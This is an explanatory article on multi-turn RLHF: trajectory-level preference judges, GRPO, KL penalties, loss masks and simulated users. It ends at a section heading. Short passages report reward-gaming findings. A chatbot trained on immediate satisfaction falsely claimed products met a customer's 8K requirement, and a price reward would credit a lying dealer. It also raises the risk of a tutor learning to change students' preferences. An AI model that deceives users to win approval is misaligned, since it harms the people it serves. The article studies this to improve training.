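# Training multi-turn language models on preferences between whole trajectories, without a hand-crafted reward

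## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and hand-crafted rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Developers of the leading chatbots use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's choices between replies. In a newer version, a second language model compares complete conversations, or complete attempts at a task with tools, and picks the one that went better. This version borrows from two older methods, RLHF on single replies and reinforcement learning with hand-written scoring rules.

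A tutoring example shows why one might train a model on preferences between whole conversations, without a hand-crafted reward. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) had one language model play a teacher and another play a student, whose learning habits the teacher couldn't see. In one sample lesson on the periodic table, the student asks to discuss the material as a class. The teacher refuses, calling class discussions a waste of time, and the student gives up. In another lesson, the teacher admits to preferring lectures but agrees to try a discussion, and by the end the student understands the material.

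It is much easier to tell which of two lessons went better than to write a function that scores a transcript correctly. A rule that counted how often the student wrote "understand" would give credit for "I'm not sure I understand", which is how the student opens the bad lesson. So Lang and colleagues wrote a short description of good teaching (clear and enthusiastic explanation, students who feel free to ask questions) and prompted a large model to read two transcripts and output 1 or 2 to indicate the better lesson. A model used this way is called a judge, and the written criteria are its rubric.

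A turn is a teacher's message and the student's answer, and a trajectory is the whole record from the opening prompt to the end. The teacher is the model being trained. It acts as the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next turn.

### The single-turn pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for RLHF on language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but had no particular tendency to follow instructions, and hired about 40 contractors.

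In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The model then produced several replies to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Ranking four to nine replies at once saved time over comparing two at a time, because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise choices. The researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score. The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The policy wrote a reply, the reward model scored it, and an update made high-scoring replies more likely.

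No person scores anything in that last step, so the contractors' choices affect the policy only through the reward model. Those choices are noisy, since contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models predict them imperfectly. The models predicted the choices of contractors who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time. Even so, contractors preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

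### From choices to scores

People's choices are a list of winners and losers, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that each reply y has a hidden score r(y), and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people pick one reply over the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′))

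The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If one reply scores 2 and another scores 1, the gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so people should pick the first reply 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives an even split. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. The reward model's scores are poor at first. For each choice, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reply the person chose. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first reply and 1.31 if they chose the second. Adjusting the network to reduce the total penalty tends to raise the scores of chosen replies and lower those of rejected ones.

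The formula makes the strong assumption that each reply can be given a single score. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that measured preferences may not fit a single ranking, a problem that grows as the setting gets more complex. One alternative is a preference model, which looks at two outputs together and predicts which one people will prefer, without scoring either alone.

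### The KL penalty

A policy that simply maximised the reward model's score would get into trouble, since the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from. Push hard enough and the policy will find strange replies that score well and that nobody likes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a cost for drifting away from the fine-tuned model they had started with, which serves as the reference policy:

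objective = average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, π(y | x) is the probability the current policy gives to reply y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the reference policy gives to the same reply. The average is over replies the current policy writes. Averaged this way, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which gives the KL penalty its name.

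Suppose a reply scores 2.0, the policy is eight times as likely to write it as the reference policy is, and β is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21, which reduces the reply's score to 1.79. A plainer reply that scores 1.85 and is equally likely under both policies has no penalty, so it ranks higher. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy but leaves it less room to increase the score. The penalty limits the damage from errors in the score but does not correct them.

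### GRPO

A raw score is a poor guide to how the policy should change, because a score of 3 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 1 but bad where it usually gets 5. Training needs the advantage, which is how much better an attempt did than the policy's average from the same starting point. InstructGPT's algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates that average with a second large network trained alongside the policy.

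Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, drops the second network. It samples several attempts at the same prompt and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four attempts score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training makes the last attempt more likely and the first two less likely, and does not push the third either way. Every token (a word or word fragment) in an attempt gets the same advantage. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how far one round of updates can move the policy, and training usually keeps a KL penalty.

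The formula works with scores from any source. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the score is 1 if a program finds that the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. In *OR Else* (2026), it comes from a reward model. Adding 10 to every score in the group, or doubling them all, doesn't change the result, so the scorer only has to rate the attempts relative to one another, which suits a judge that compares them.

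If all the attempts at a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the scores are nearly the same, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns small differences into large advantages. Some researchers skip the division for that reason, though Lambert points out that this gives less weight to hard prompts where only one attempt succeeded, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

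### Rewards written by hand

RLHF is unusual in reinforcement learning because it learns the reward from human choices. In the classical setting, the designer writes the reward down. Lambert's textbook example is a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. That rule is short, easy to compute and easy to check, and it captures nearly everything one wants from a thermostat.

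Some language tasks have rewards that are nearly as easy to define. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of eight tasks for testing reinforcement learning on language models over many turns, includes chess, Wordle, Twenty Questions and a negotiation called Car Dealer, each with a reward tied to its goal. When Lang and colleagues trained on Car Dealer, the reward was the sale price, which they needed a language model to find in the transcript. Price is a reasonable score for a salesman, but it leaves a lot out. For example, a dealer that lies about the car earns the same reward as one that describes it honestly if both sell at the same price.

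Open conversation produces no number that can serve as a reward, so the designer has to invent one. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, designed a three-term reward for chatbots that tended to answer everything with "I don't know". The first term favoured turns that were unlikely to draw a dull answer, measured against a hand-made list of eight such answers, including "I have no idea". The second penalised a speaker for two consecutive turns that meant nearly the same thing. The third rewarded replies that fitted the preceding turns. The terms had weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively.

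Training with the reward improved the system mostly over the length of a conversation. Human judges compared 200 simulated five-turn conversations with those of the system before this training. They preferred the trained system's conversations 72% of the time and the older system's 12% of the time, and the rest were ties. On single replies, the split was only 40% to 36%.

The trained chatbot also fell into loops. Two copies would ask each other's name and age, answer "Daniel" and "Twelve", and start again. The penalty on repetition covered only consecutive turns by the same speaker, so it did not catch a cycle of two questions. A fourth reward term could penalize longer cycles, but other failures would presumably require more terms. Li and colleagues wrote that a manual reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and they would have preferred rewards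 from real people.

Judges of the 2016 system compared two whole conversations and picked the better one, but their choices served only to grade the finished system. Trajectory-level training now uses this kind of preference as its training signal. Lambert's general reason for using such a signal is that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

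### What is actually new

Single-turn RLHF doesn't use a hand-crafted reward, so the lack of one is not what distinguishes training on whole trajectories. OpenAI trained its reward model on contractors' rankings instead of writing a formula for a helpful reply. The choice between a hand-crafted reward and preferences is separate from the choice between judging single turns and judging whole trajectories, as the grid below shows.

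| | Score for one reply | Score for a whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Rule written by people | Checking the answer to a mathematics problem | Sale price in Car Dealer |
| Learned from comparisons, or given by a judge | Standard RLHF | Comparing two complete tutoring lessons |

The tutoring example differs from classical reinforcement learning for dialogue and agents because it uses no hand-crafted reward formula, and from standard RLHF because it judges the whole lesson. In InstructGPT's training, each episode consisted of one prompt and one reply, and ended once the reward model scored the reply. The prompt could contain an earlier conversation, but nothing the user might say afterwards could affect the reward. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), points out that a tutor's intervention may alter the student's next reply, so the value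 of a turn depends partly on how it shapes the turns that follow.

The phrase "without a hand-crafted reward" also needs qualifying, because people still write the rubric. A careless rubric can leave out honesty as easily as a reward based on sale price. But a rubric can use words like "enthusiastically" and rely on the judge to recognise enthusiasm, while a formula would need a definition that a computer can calculate.

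### Where the human went

The preference labels in RLHF no longer come only from humans. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which Lambert describes as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, called the constitution. In one part of the method, a model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and was then trained on the revisions. In the other part, a language model replaced the human labeller. It received a prompt, some principles and two answers marked A and B, and the preferred answer was the one whose letter the model gave the higher probability. The researchers then trained a reward model on these labels and followed the usual RLHF pipeline.

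The same work introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. A 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues, titled RLAIF, compared AI labels directly with human ones. Using AI labels soon became routine, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI preference costs less than a cent.

It is less settled whether the cheaper AI labels are as good as human ones. Some early studies found that AI labels could replace human labels entirely, especially when the studies tested only chat. Later work with broader tests got the best results by having people label the hard cases and a model label the rest. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. That bias is a concern for reinforcement learning because random errors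 tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons, while a consistent bias pushes the policy the same way every time.

Much of the research on whole trajectories uses only preferences from AI models, even when a paper's title suggests otherwise. Lang and colleagues have "Human Feedback" in their title, but the preferences in their tutoring experiments came from Google's Gemini Ultra. They write that the goal in that environment is to match Gemini Ultra's preferences, and that an evaluation by people would only be a proxy for that.

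## How comparing whole conversations differs from comparing single replies

The single-turn pipeline needs only a prompt, a reply and a score. A ten-turn lesson also has a student, whose answers depend on what the teacher says, so the mathematics has to make room for the student too. Lang and colleagues describe the lesson as a contextual Markov decision process, the standard way in reinforcement learning to write down a task with several steps. It has five parts:

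- The context, c, is the opening prompt, such as an instruction to teach the periodic table.
- The state, x_h, is the conversation so far, at the moment when the policy has to write turn h. (In the single-turn formulas, x was the prompt.)
- The action, y_h, is the policy's whole message at that turn.
- The transition, p(x_{h+1} | c, x_h, y_h), gives the probability of each possible next state, which consists of the old conversation, the policy's message and the user's reply.
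- The horizon, H, is the number of turns, so x_{H+1} is the finished conversation.

The transition is random because the same message can get different replies. If the teacher proposes a discussion, one student might ask a question and another might say it sounds boring. For a model that works with tools, the state is the user's request and the results so far, the action is the next tool call, and the transition adds the tool's output.

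No step has a reward. The only feedback is a choice between two finished conversations with the same context:

P(x_{H+1} preferred to x′_{H+1} | c)

For each label, the policy completes two conversations from the same opening prompt, and the judge picks the better one. The shared prompt matters because comparing a lesson on the periodic table with one on the French Revolution would partly measure which topic is easier to teach. Everything after the prompt may differ. Lang and colleagues assume that the two conversations' chances of being preferred add up to 1, but they don't assume, as the Bradley-Terry model does, that each conversation has a hidden score.

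Setting H to 1 gives single-turn RLHF. The episode ends after one message, so the transition no longer matters, and any earlier turns in the prompt are fixed text. The survey by Li and colleagues separates static from interactive benchmarks in the same way, treating a benchmark as static if nothing the model writes changes what it reads next.

### Why turn-by-turn ratings mislead

Lang and colleagues object to applying the single-turn method at every turn, because the quality of a message can depend heavily on what comes later. Under that approach, the policy would write two candidate messages at each turn, and a labeller would pick the better one before the conversation continued. A seller who opens with a very high price seems to have made a mistake if the buyer balks, but the price may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. A chatbot that answers a question with another question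 seems unhelpful until the user supplies the missing detail.

Suppose users ask an assistant for a hotel in Cambridge, and half of them mean the English city while the other half mean the one in Massachusetts. An assistant that immediately lists hotels in England succeeds 50% of the time. An assistant that first asks which Cambridge the user means succeeds 90% of the time and fails only when users give up or answer unclearly. A labeller who sees only the assistant's first reply compares a list of hotels with a question, and the list looks better.

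If the labeller instead reads both conversations to the end and prefers the one that succeeded, the same two opening messages produce labels that favour the question. Asking succeeds while the direct answer fails in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of pairs. Both succeed in another 45% and both fail in 5%, so 50% of pairs are ties. If the labeller splits the ties evenly, asking wins 45% + 25% = 70% of the comparisons.

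The way ties are labelled can change what the assistant learns. If the labeller gave every tie to the direct answer because it saves the user's time, asking would win only 45% of the pairs, and training would teach the assistant to guess. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) also breaks ties in favour of the direct answer, but avoids this problem by first calculating the share of users each opening message ends up satisfying. The tie-break applies only if the shares are equal. In the Cambridge example, the shares are 90% for asking and 50% for the direct answer, so asking wins.

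Zhang and colleagues suspect that chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions because of how preferences are usually labelled. Given an ambiguous question about football, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of "football". The researchers simulated users with different meanings in mind, let each one answer the model's clarifying question, and based the preference on the model's next reply. Across three base models, this method gave 4–5% higher F1 scores than standard preference labels. F1 here measures how well the system's answers match the ones users wanted. The experiment tests the argument in its simplest form, because the conversations had only one extra exchange and the questions had short factual answers.

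A careful labeller comparing single replies can look ahead to how the conversation might continue. Lang and colleagues tried this by showing the judge an unfinished lesson with two possible teacher messages and asking which would lead to a better interaction. The judge then has to predict how both the student and the teacher will behave. In a stronger version, they continued the lesson from each message and had the judge compare the endings, which removes the need to predict. *CollabLLM* (2025) takes a similar approach, scoring a message by the simulated conversations that follow it.

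Lang and colleagues found that both of their turn-level versions performed worse than training on whole lessons. They conjecture that even a good estimate of a message's value goes out of date, because the policy that will finish the lesson keeps changing during training. They also point out that two messages at turn six share the same first five turns, so comparing them can't show that the teacher should have opened the lesson differently.

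Turn-level ratings have advantages. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared ways for people to rate chatbots and found that rating each turn draws attention to small differences, while a rating at the end better captures the conversation as a whole. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues for rating single turns because a user's aims can shift partway through a conversation and a few turns may dominate the experience. A rating of the whole conversation doesn't identify those turns.

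The end of a conversation can also be too early to judge the chatbot's advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a shopping chatbot on preferences between interactions, with a large language model playing the customer. Only the chatbot could see the full product details. When the simulated customer judged interactions as soon as they ended, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, though neither did. When the simulated customer saw the outcome of the purchase before judging, benefit rose along with satisfaction. So the reason to wait for the user's reply before judging a message also applies to waiting until the user has acted on advice before judging it.

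### Training only the last turn

Developers often have a large set of recorded conversations and a single-turn training program. The usual shortcut is to treat everything before the model's last message as a long prompt and train on that last message alone. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, describe this as the simplest way to turn a multi-turn task into a single-turn one.

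The shortcut never gives the policy credit for a message that helps later, since nothing comes after the last turn. It also causes covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model sees in training and those it meets in use. The recorded turns came from another model, but in a real conversation the policy has to continue from its own earlier turns, including its mistakes. If the recorded assistant always found out the user's budget by turn two and the policy tends not to, the policy gets no training in what to do at turn five without knowing the budget.

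Gao and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of the mismatch. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the last turn only, and the model wrote both candidate replies. The earlier turns came from a fixed dataset in one condition and from the model's own conversations with a simulated user in the other. They repeated this with three algorithms (DPO, REBEL and RLOO), which differ in how they turn scores for rival replies into an update. The table gives win rates in per cent against the original model, as judged by GPT-4 on 500 test conversations.

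| Algorithm | Source of the earlier turns | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed dataset | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | The policy itself | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | Fixed dataset | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | The policy itself | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| RLOO | Fixed dataset | 48.4 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| RLOO | The policy itself | 46.2 | 46.2 | 48.0 |

Training on the policy's own histories instead of the fixed dataset raises the win rate by two to four points on average. At turn 1, when there is no history yet, the fixed dataset does as well or better with two of the three algorithms, but by turn 5 it does worse with all three. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so only REBEL's gap of 9.4 points at turn 5 is convincing by itself, but the agreement among the three algorithms makes chance a less likely explanation.

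The effect isn't always that large. Gao and colleagues also ran a version where the user's questions came from existing datasets and didn't depend on the model's replies. In that version, using the policy's own replies in the history added about three points on one dataset and less than one on the other. One would expect a smaller effect, because a policy can't lead the conversation somewhere unfamiliar if the next question is already fixed.

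### The KL penalty over a conversation

Training on whole conversations still needs a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference policy. The penalty now has to compare probabilities of entire conversations, which seems to require knowing how likely the user was to say each thing. It doesn't. Leaving out the context for brevity, the probability of a trajectory is a product in which the policy and the user alternate:

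P(trajectory) = π(y₁ | x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · π(y₂ | x₂) · p(x₃ | x₂, y₂) · …

For the reference policy, the π terms change to π_ref, but the p terms stay the same, because the user responds to the conversation and not to the network that wrote it. Dividing one product by the other cancels every p. The logarithm then turns the remaining product into a sum:

log( P_π / P_ref ) = sum over turns of log( π(y_h | x_h) / π_ref(y_h | x_h) )

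If the policy's messages in a three-turn conversation are 2, 1 and 4 times as likely as they would be under the reference policy, the whole conversation is 8 times as likely, however predictable the user's replies were. The penalty is the same as for a single reply that is 8 times as likely.

Averaging over the conversations that the policy produces gives the result that Lang and colleagues prove:

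KL over whole trajectories = average of [ sum over turns of KL(π, π_ref) at state x_h ]

The user still affects the average because their replies help determine which states the policy reaches. But the trainer can compute the penalty from transcripts and the two models' probabilities, without a model of the user.

The KL penalty grows with the length of the conversation, while the judge's preference stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy differs from the reference by a KL of 0.5 at every turn and β is 0.1. The penalty is then 0.05 for one turn and 0.5 for ten, and 0.5 is as much as the policy could gain by going from an even chance of winning to a certain win. A β that works for single replies may therefore be much too large for long conversations.

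Despite the cancellation, the user's randomness can still cause problems. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy to increase the preferred output's log-ratio, as defined above, relative to the rejected output's. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) extended DPO to trajectories in which a model writes code and reads the output. They show that the simple extension leads to the best policy only if the conversation so far fully determines each reply from outside. That holds for a code interpreter, which returns the same output for the same program. With a human user, an extra term remains, equal to how much better or worse the user's replies turned out than expected, so a teacher who happened to get a cooperative student would receive credit for that luck.

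### Leaving out text that the model didn't write

Training adjusts the policy's weights to make the better trajectory more likely. In the product above, the p terms for the user's replies and the tools' outputs don't depend on those weights, so those words should contribute nothing to the update.

The training program receives a transcript as one string of tokens, and a language model can assign a probability to every token, including the student's. Without a correction, training on a conversation the teacher won would also teach the policy to write the student's lines. Developers therefore apply a loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps only the tokens the policy wrote. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to use a search engine, applies the mask to both the main training objective and the KL penalty. It also divides by the number of tokens the policy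 wrote, so a long search result doesn't dilute the update.

The masked text stays in the context, where the policy can read it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training a model to query databases, explains that later turns have to use the rows the database returned, but training on those rows would reward the policy for memorising the contents of particular databases.

The harm from leaving out the mask varies between experiments. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 36.07 on seven question-answering tests with the mask and 34.53 without it, with identical scores on two of the tests. In *Tool-Star* (2025), which trained a model of similar size to combine several tools, removing the mask made the reward collapse quickly to −1. The paper suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable than feedback from one. Both projects used rule-based rewards, but the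 same argument for the mask applies when the reward comes from a judge.

The judge should read both sides of the whole conversation. The student's "I think I get it now" is some of the best evidence that the lesson worked, even though the policy isn't trained directly on those words.

### Credit, cost and the two pipelines side by side

A single-turn label applies to one message, but a label on two ten-turn conversations applies to twenty, and some of the messages in the winning conversation were probably bad. *RTPO* (2026) explains why giving every turn the trajectory's advantage is unreliable. By turn five, two conversations from the same prompt have usually reached different states, so the difference in their results depends on the situation the policy was already in and the luck of later replies, as well as the quality of the fifth message.

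Whole conversations also take longer to produce, since the policy can't write its second message until it receives a reply to the first. Lang and colleagues used 16 of Google's TPU chips, and each training step took about ten seconds and covered one ten-turn episode. Their largest policy had only 3 billion parameters. The replies can also cost money. *ZeroSearch* puts the price of about 64,000 Google queries at $586.70, compared with $17.70 in computing costs for a small model that imitates a search engine.

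Training on multi-turn data does not guarantee a better multi-turn model. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on single-turn examples of tool use and another on multi-turn examples. On multi-turn test tasks, the single-turn copy scored 20.2 and the multi-turn copy scored 15.9. The experiment had only one run of each and compared formats of training data, not kinds of preference label. As an explanation, the paper suggests that the quality of the trajectories, and how well they match the test, may matter more than their number.

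| Stage | Single-turn RLHF | Training on whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy samples | Several replies to one prompt | Several complete conversations or task attempts from one opening prompt |
| Who responds between turns | Nobody, since any earlier turns are fixed text | A user, a user simulator or a tool, in response to the policy's own messages |
| What the labeller compares | Replies that share the same history | Finished trajectories that share only the opening prompt |
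| What the labeller must read | One history and the rival replies, while guessing what would happen next | Every turn of each trajectory, including the replies from users and tools |
| How training assigns credit | The verdict applies to one reply | One verdict covers many turns, and training has to share it out |
| What it costs | One message per sample and short reading for each label | Many messages in sequence, replies from users or tools, and long reading for each label |

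## Producing the conversations to be compared

To produce conversations for a judge to compare, the trainer needs a set of tasks, something to answer the policy between its turns, and a rule for when to end each conversation.

In most of the tasks, the user knows something that the policy can't see, because otherwise the policy could finish the job without talking to anyone. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) contains 2,620 such tasks for testing models that use tools. In one, the user asks when an upcoming "big game" takes place, and the hidden details are the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October. A policy that searches without first asking about the sport and the team will probably find the wrong game.

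### One round of data generation

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small assistants with GRPO on complete conversations. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The training program draws a task, which is a short description of what a user wants, such as a more concise version of a text. A language model wrote these descriptions by summarising real chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models.
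2. A user simulator, a language model that plays the user, reads the description and sends the policy a message.
3. The policy replies. It can read the messages but not the description.
4. The two alternate until the simulator writes a special end marker or the conversation reaches five turns. Five turns are enough for 91% of the conversations in WildChat.
5. The program runs the same task several times. Both models pick their words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
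6. Two judge models read each finished conversation, together with the description, and score it from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
7. GRPO updates the policy, and the next round starts with the new version.

To get pairwise verdicts, a trainer would only have to change step 6 to show the judge two attempts at a time. Giving the judge the description lets it check whether the user got what they wanted, which may not be clear from the transcript alone.

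The stopping rule depends on the task. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers of businesses on a mobile app and ended a session when the customer left contact details or dropped out, or when the session reached the turn limit. In *ToolTurns*, the policy has one command for asking the user a question and another for giving its final answer, and it can exchange at most 15 messages with its tools before it has to answer. A limit that is too low can bias the comparison, since an assistant that asks questions in two of its five turns has only three left to use the answers.

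### What the simulated user is told

The cheapest user simulator is an ordinary chatbot with a long prompt. *CollabLLM*'s prompt for writing tasks contains the conversation so far, a description of what the user wants and a finished document that would satisfy the user. It instructs the model to stay in character, be vague at first, mention personal preferences and make occasional mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". Before each message, the model writes notes, hidden from the assistant, on what the assistant has produced so far and how it falls short of the goal. The model ends the chat when the goal is met or when it judges that the assistant can't help.

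The alternative is to fine-tune a model on what real users wrote. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, describe the usual recipe, which minimises

loss = − sum over turns of log P(user's next message | conversation so far)

on logs of real chats. It is the loss mask from the previous section turned round, with the user's words kept and the assistant's left out. A simulator trained this way sounds like a user but is hard to steer, so developers usually also give it a summary of what the original user wanted. At training time the model learns to continue from that summary, and later the trainer can supply a new one.

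### How simulated users go wrong

Companies train chatbots to be helpful and clear, but real users often aren't. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found in *SimulatorArena* that people being tutored in mathematics wrote about 16 words per message, while GPT-4o, prompted to play a student, wrote about 90. Its messages were also too polite and spelled out all of the student's reasoning.

This kind of user makes the policy's job too easy. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one agent, built on GPT-5.5, on customer-service tasks with different users. Its success rate was 63.6% with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% when any of three leading chatbots played the user. An easy user is a problem for training because it removes the difference between good and bad behaviour. If the simulated user in the Cambridge example asks for a hotel in Cambridge, Massachusetts from the start, an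 assistant that never asks questions does as well as one that does, so no judge's preferences can train the assistant to ask.

Simulated users don't all err in the same direction, though. In Chen and colleagues' data, 51% of real customers left their contact details. When general-purpose chatbots played the customers, the figure ranged from 5.8% to 79.7% depending on the model. So a trainer can't assume that a simulated user is too easy and correct for that.

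Fine-tuned simulators have the opposite weakness, in that they sound natural but stray from the task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulator that ends the chat before telling the assistant all of the user's requirements. The researchers tried to get both properties with reinforcement learning, rewarding the simulator for conveying the requirements and for fooling a small detector trained to spot simulated users. A simulator can earn the first reward by putting every requirement into its opening message. To discourage this, the researchers gave it only an abstract version of the task and kept the detailed one for scoring. They also had to keep retraining the detector, because the simulator could beat a fixed one within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns.

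A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly, had no basic faults such as repeated messages, and fooled at least one of three detectors. The new simulator produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, but more than half of its conversations still failed.

Simulated users also drift out of their roles. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulated patients with depression who cheer up after a few turns, and simulated students who switch to whatever learning style is easier to teach. A teacher model trained with such a student could learn to change students' preferences instead of adapting to them. In conversations of 10 to 60 turns, a judge model rated 82% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama's lines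 as consistent with its assigned character when it played a student, and 66% when it played a patient. Reinforcement learning with this consistency score as the reward raised the figures by about 21% and 38%. The reward may also penalise a simulator for changing with good reason, as real students and patients sometimes do.

### Whether they can stand in for people

The goal of making a simulated user's messages realistic may be to rank assistants as people would or, more ambitiously, to train an assistant that people like better. There is fairly good evidence that simulated users can do the first.

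Dou and colleagues paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine language models, for mathematics tutoring and document writing. They then replaced the people with simulators and had GPT-4o rate the assistants. They grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, and computed a rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With a plainly prompted simulator, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the user raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, the most useful profile described how the person interacts, such as message length and whether they ask for clarification. Mimicking the person's grammar and punctuation helped little.

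Training with this simulator requires real conversations, because GPT-4o wrote each profile by reading the conversation that the simulator would then re-enact. A simulator that ranks nine existing assistants correctly may still fail as a training partner, because training selects for behaviour that does well with that particular simulator.

Suh and colleagues ran the most useful experiment here because they directly tested how the simulator affects training. They changed only the simulator and kept the starting model, judges and algorithm the same. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat users. Then 283 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at every turn for at least five turns.

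| Assistant | Judges' score with the prompted user | Judges' score with a fine-tuned user new to all three assistants | Win rate with people against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the prompted user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the prompted user added 20 points to the judges' score (rescaled to run from 0 to 100), but people couldn't tell the difference. Tests using only the simulator the assistant trained with would have made the training look very successful. With an unfamiliar simulator, the assistant scored almost ten points lower than the other assistant, which is some warning of the problem. Suh and colleagues suggest that prompted users are so predictable that the policy sees only a narrow range of conversations.

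On a benchmark of real users' requests, replacing a 14-billion-parameter prompted simulator with a 32-billion-parameter one from the same family did not significantly improve the assistant trained with it, whereas a larger fine-tuned simulator did produce a better assistant. Giving the prompted simulator a real person's opening message and a persona, such as an impatient user, helped, but it still did worse than the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest on creative writing and close to zero on mathematics and code, where success depends more on getting the answer right than on handling the user.

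The experiment used an assistant with only 3 billion parameters, and the people did only English writing tasks. The 58% win rate is also a modest gain. Still, the prompted simulator's result does not seem reassuring.

Phan and colleagues extended the fine-tuning idea by training a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, on users' reports of what they were thinking, and finally with reinforcement learning on 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing their criteria partway through or not answering a clarifying question properly. They then froze the simulator and trained one agent with it and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user. Across eight environments and nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with, the agent trained with the simulator averaged 29.54 and the other averaged 26.10. The simulator-trained agent scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to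 4.6 points.

The agents learned from task rewards rather than a judge's preferences, but the result is relevant to any method that needs a simulated user. Its weakness is that all nine test users were language models. Agreement with Suh and colleagues' study makes the conclusion more believable, but *MIMESIS* itself didn't test whether people prefer the better-trained agent.

### CollabLLM

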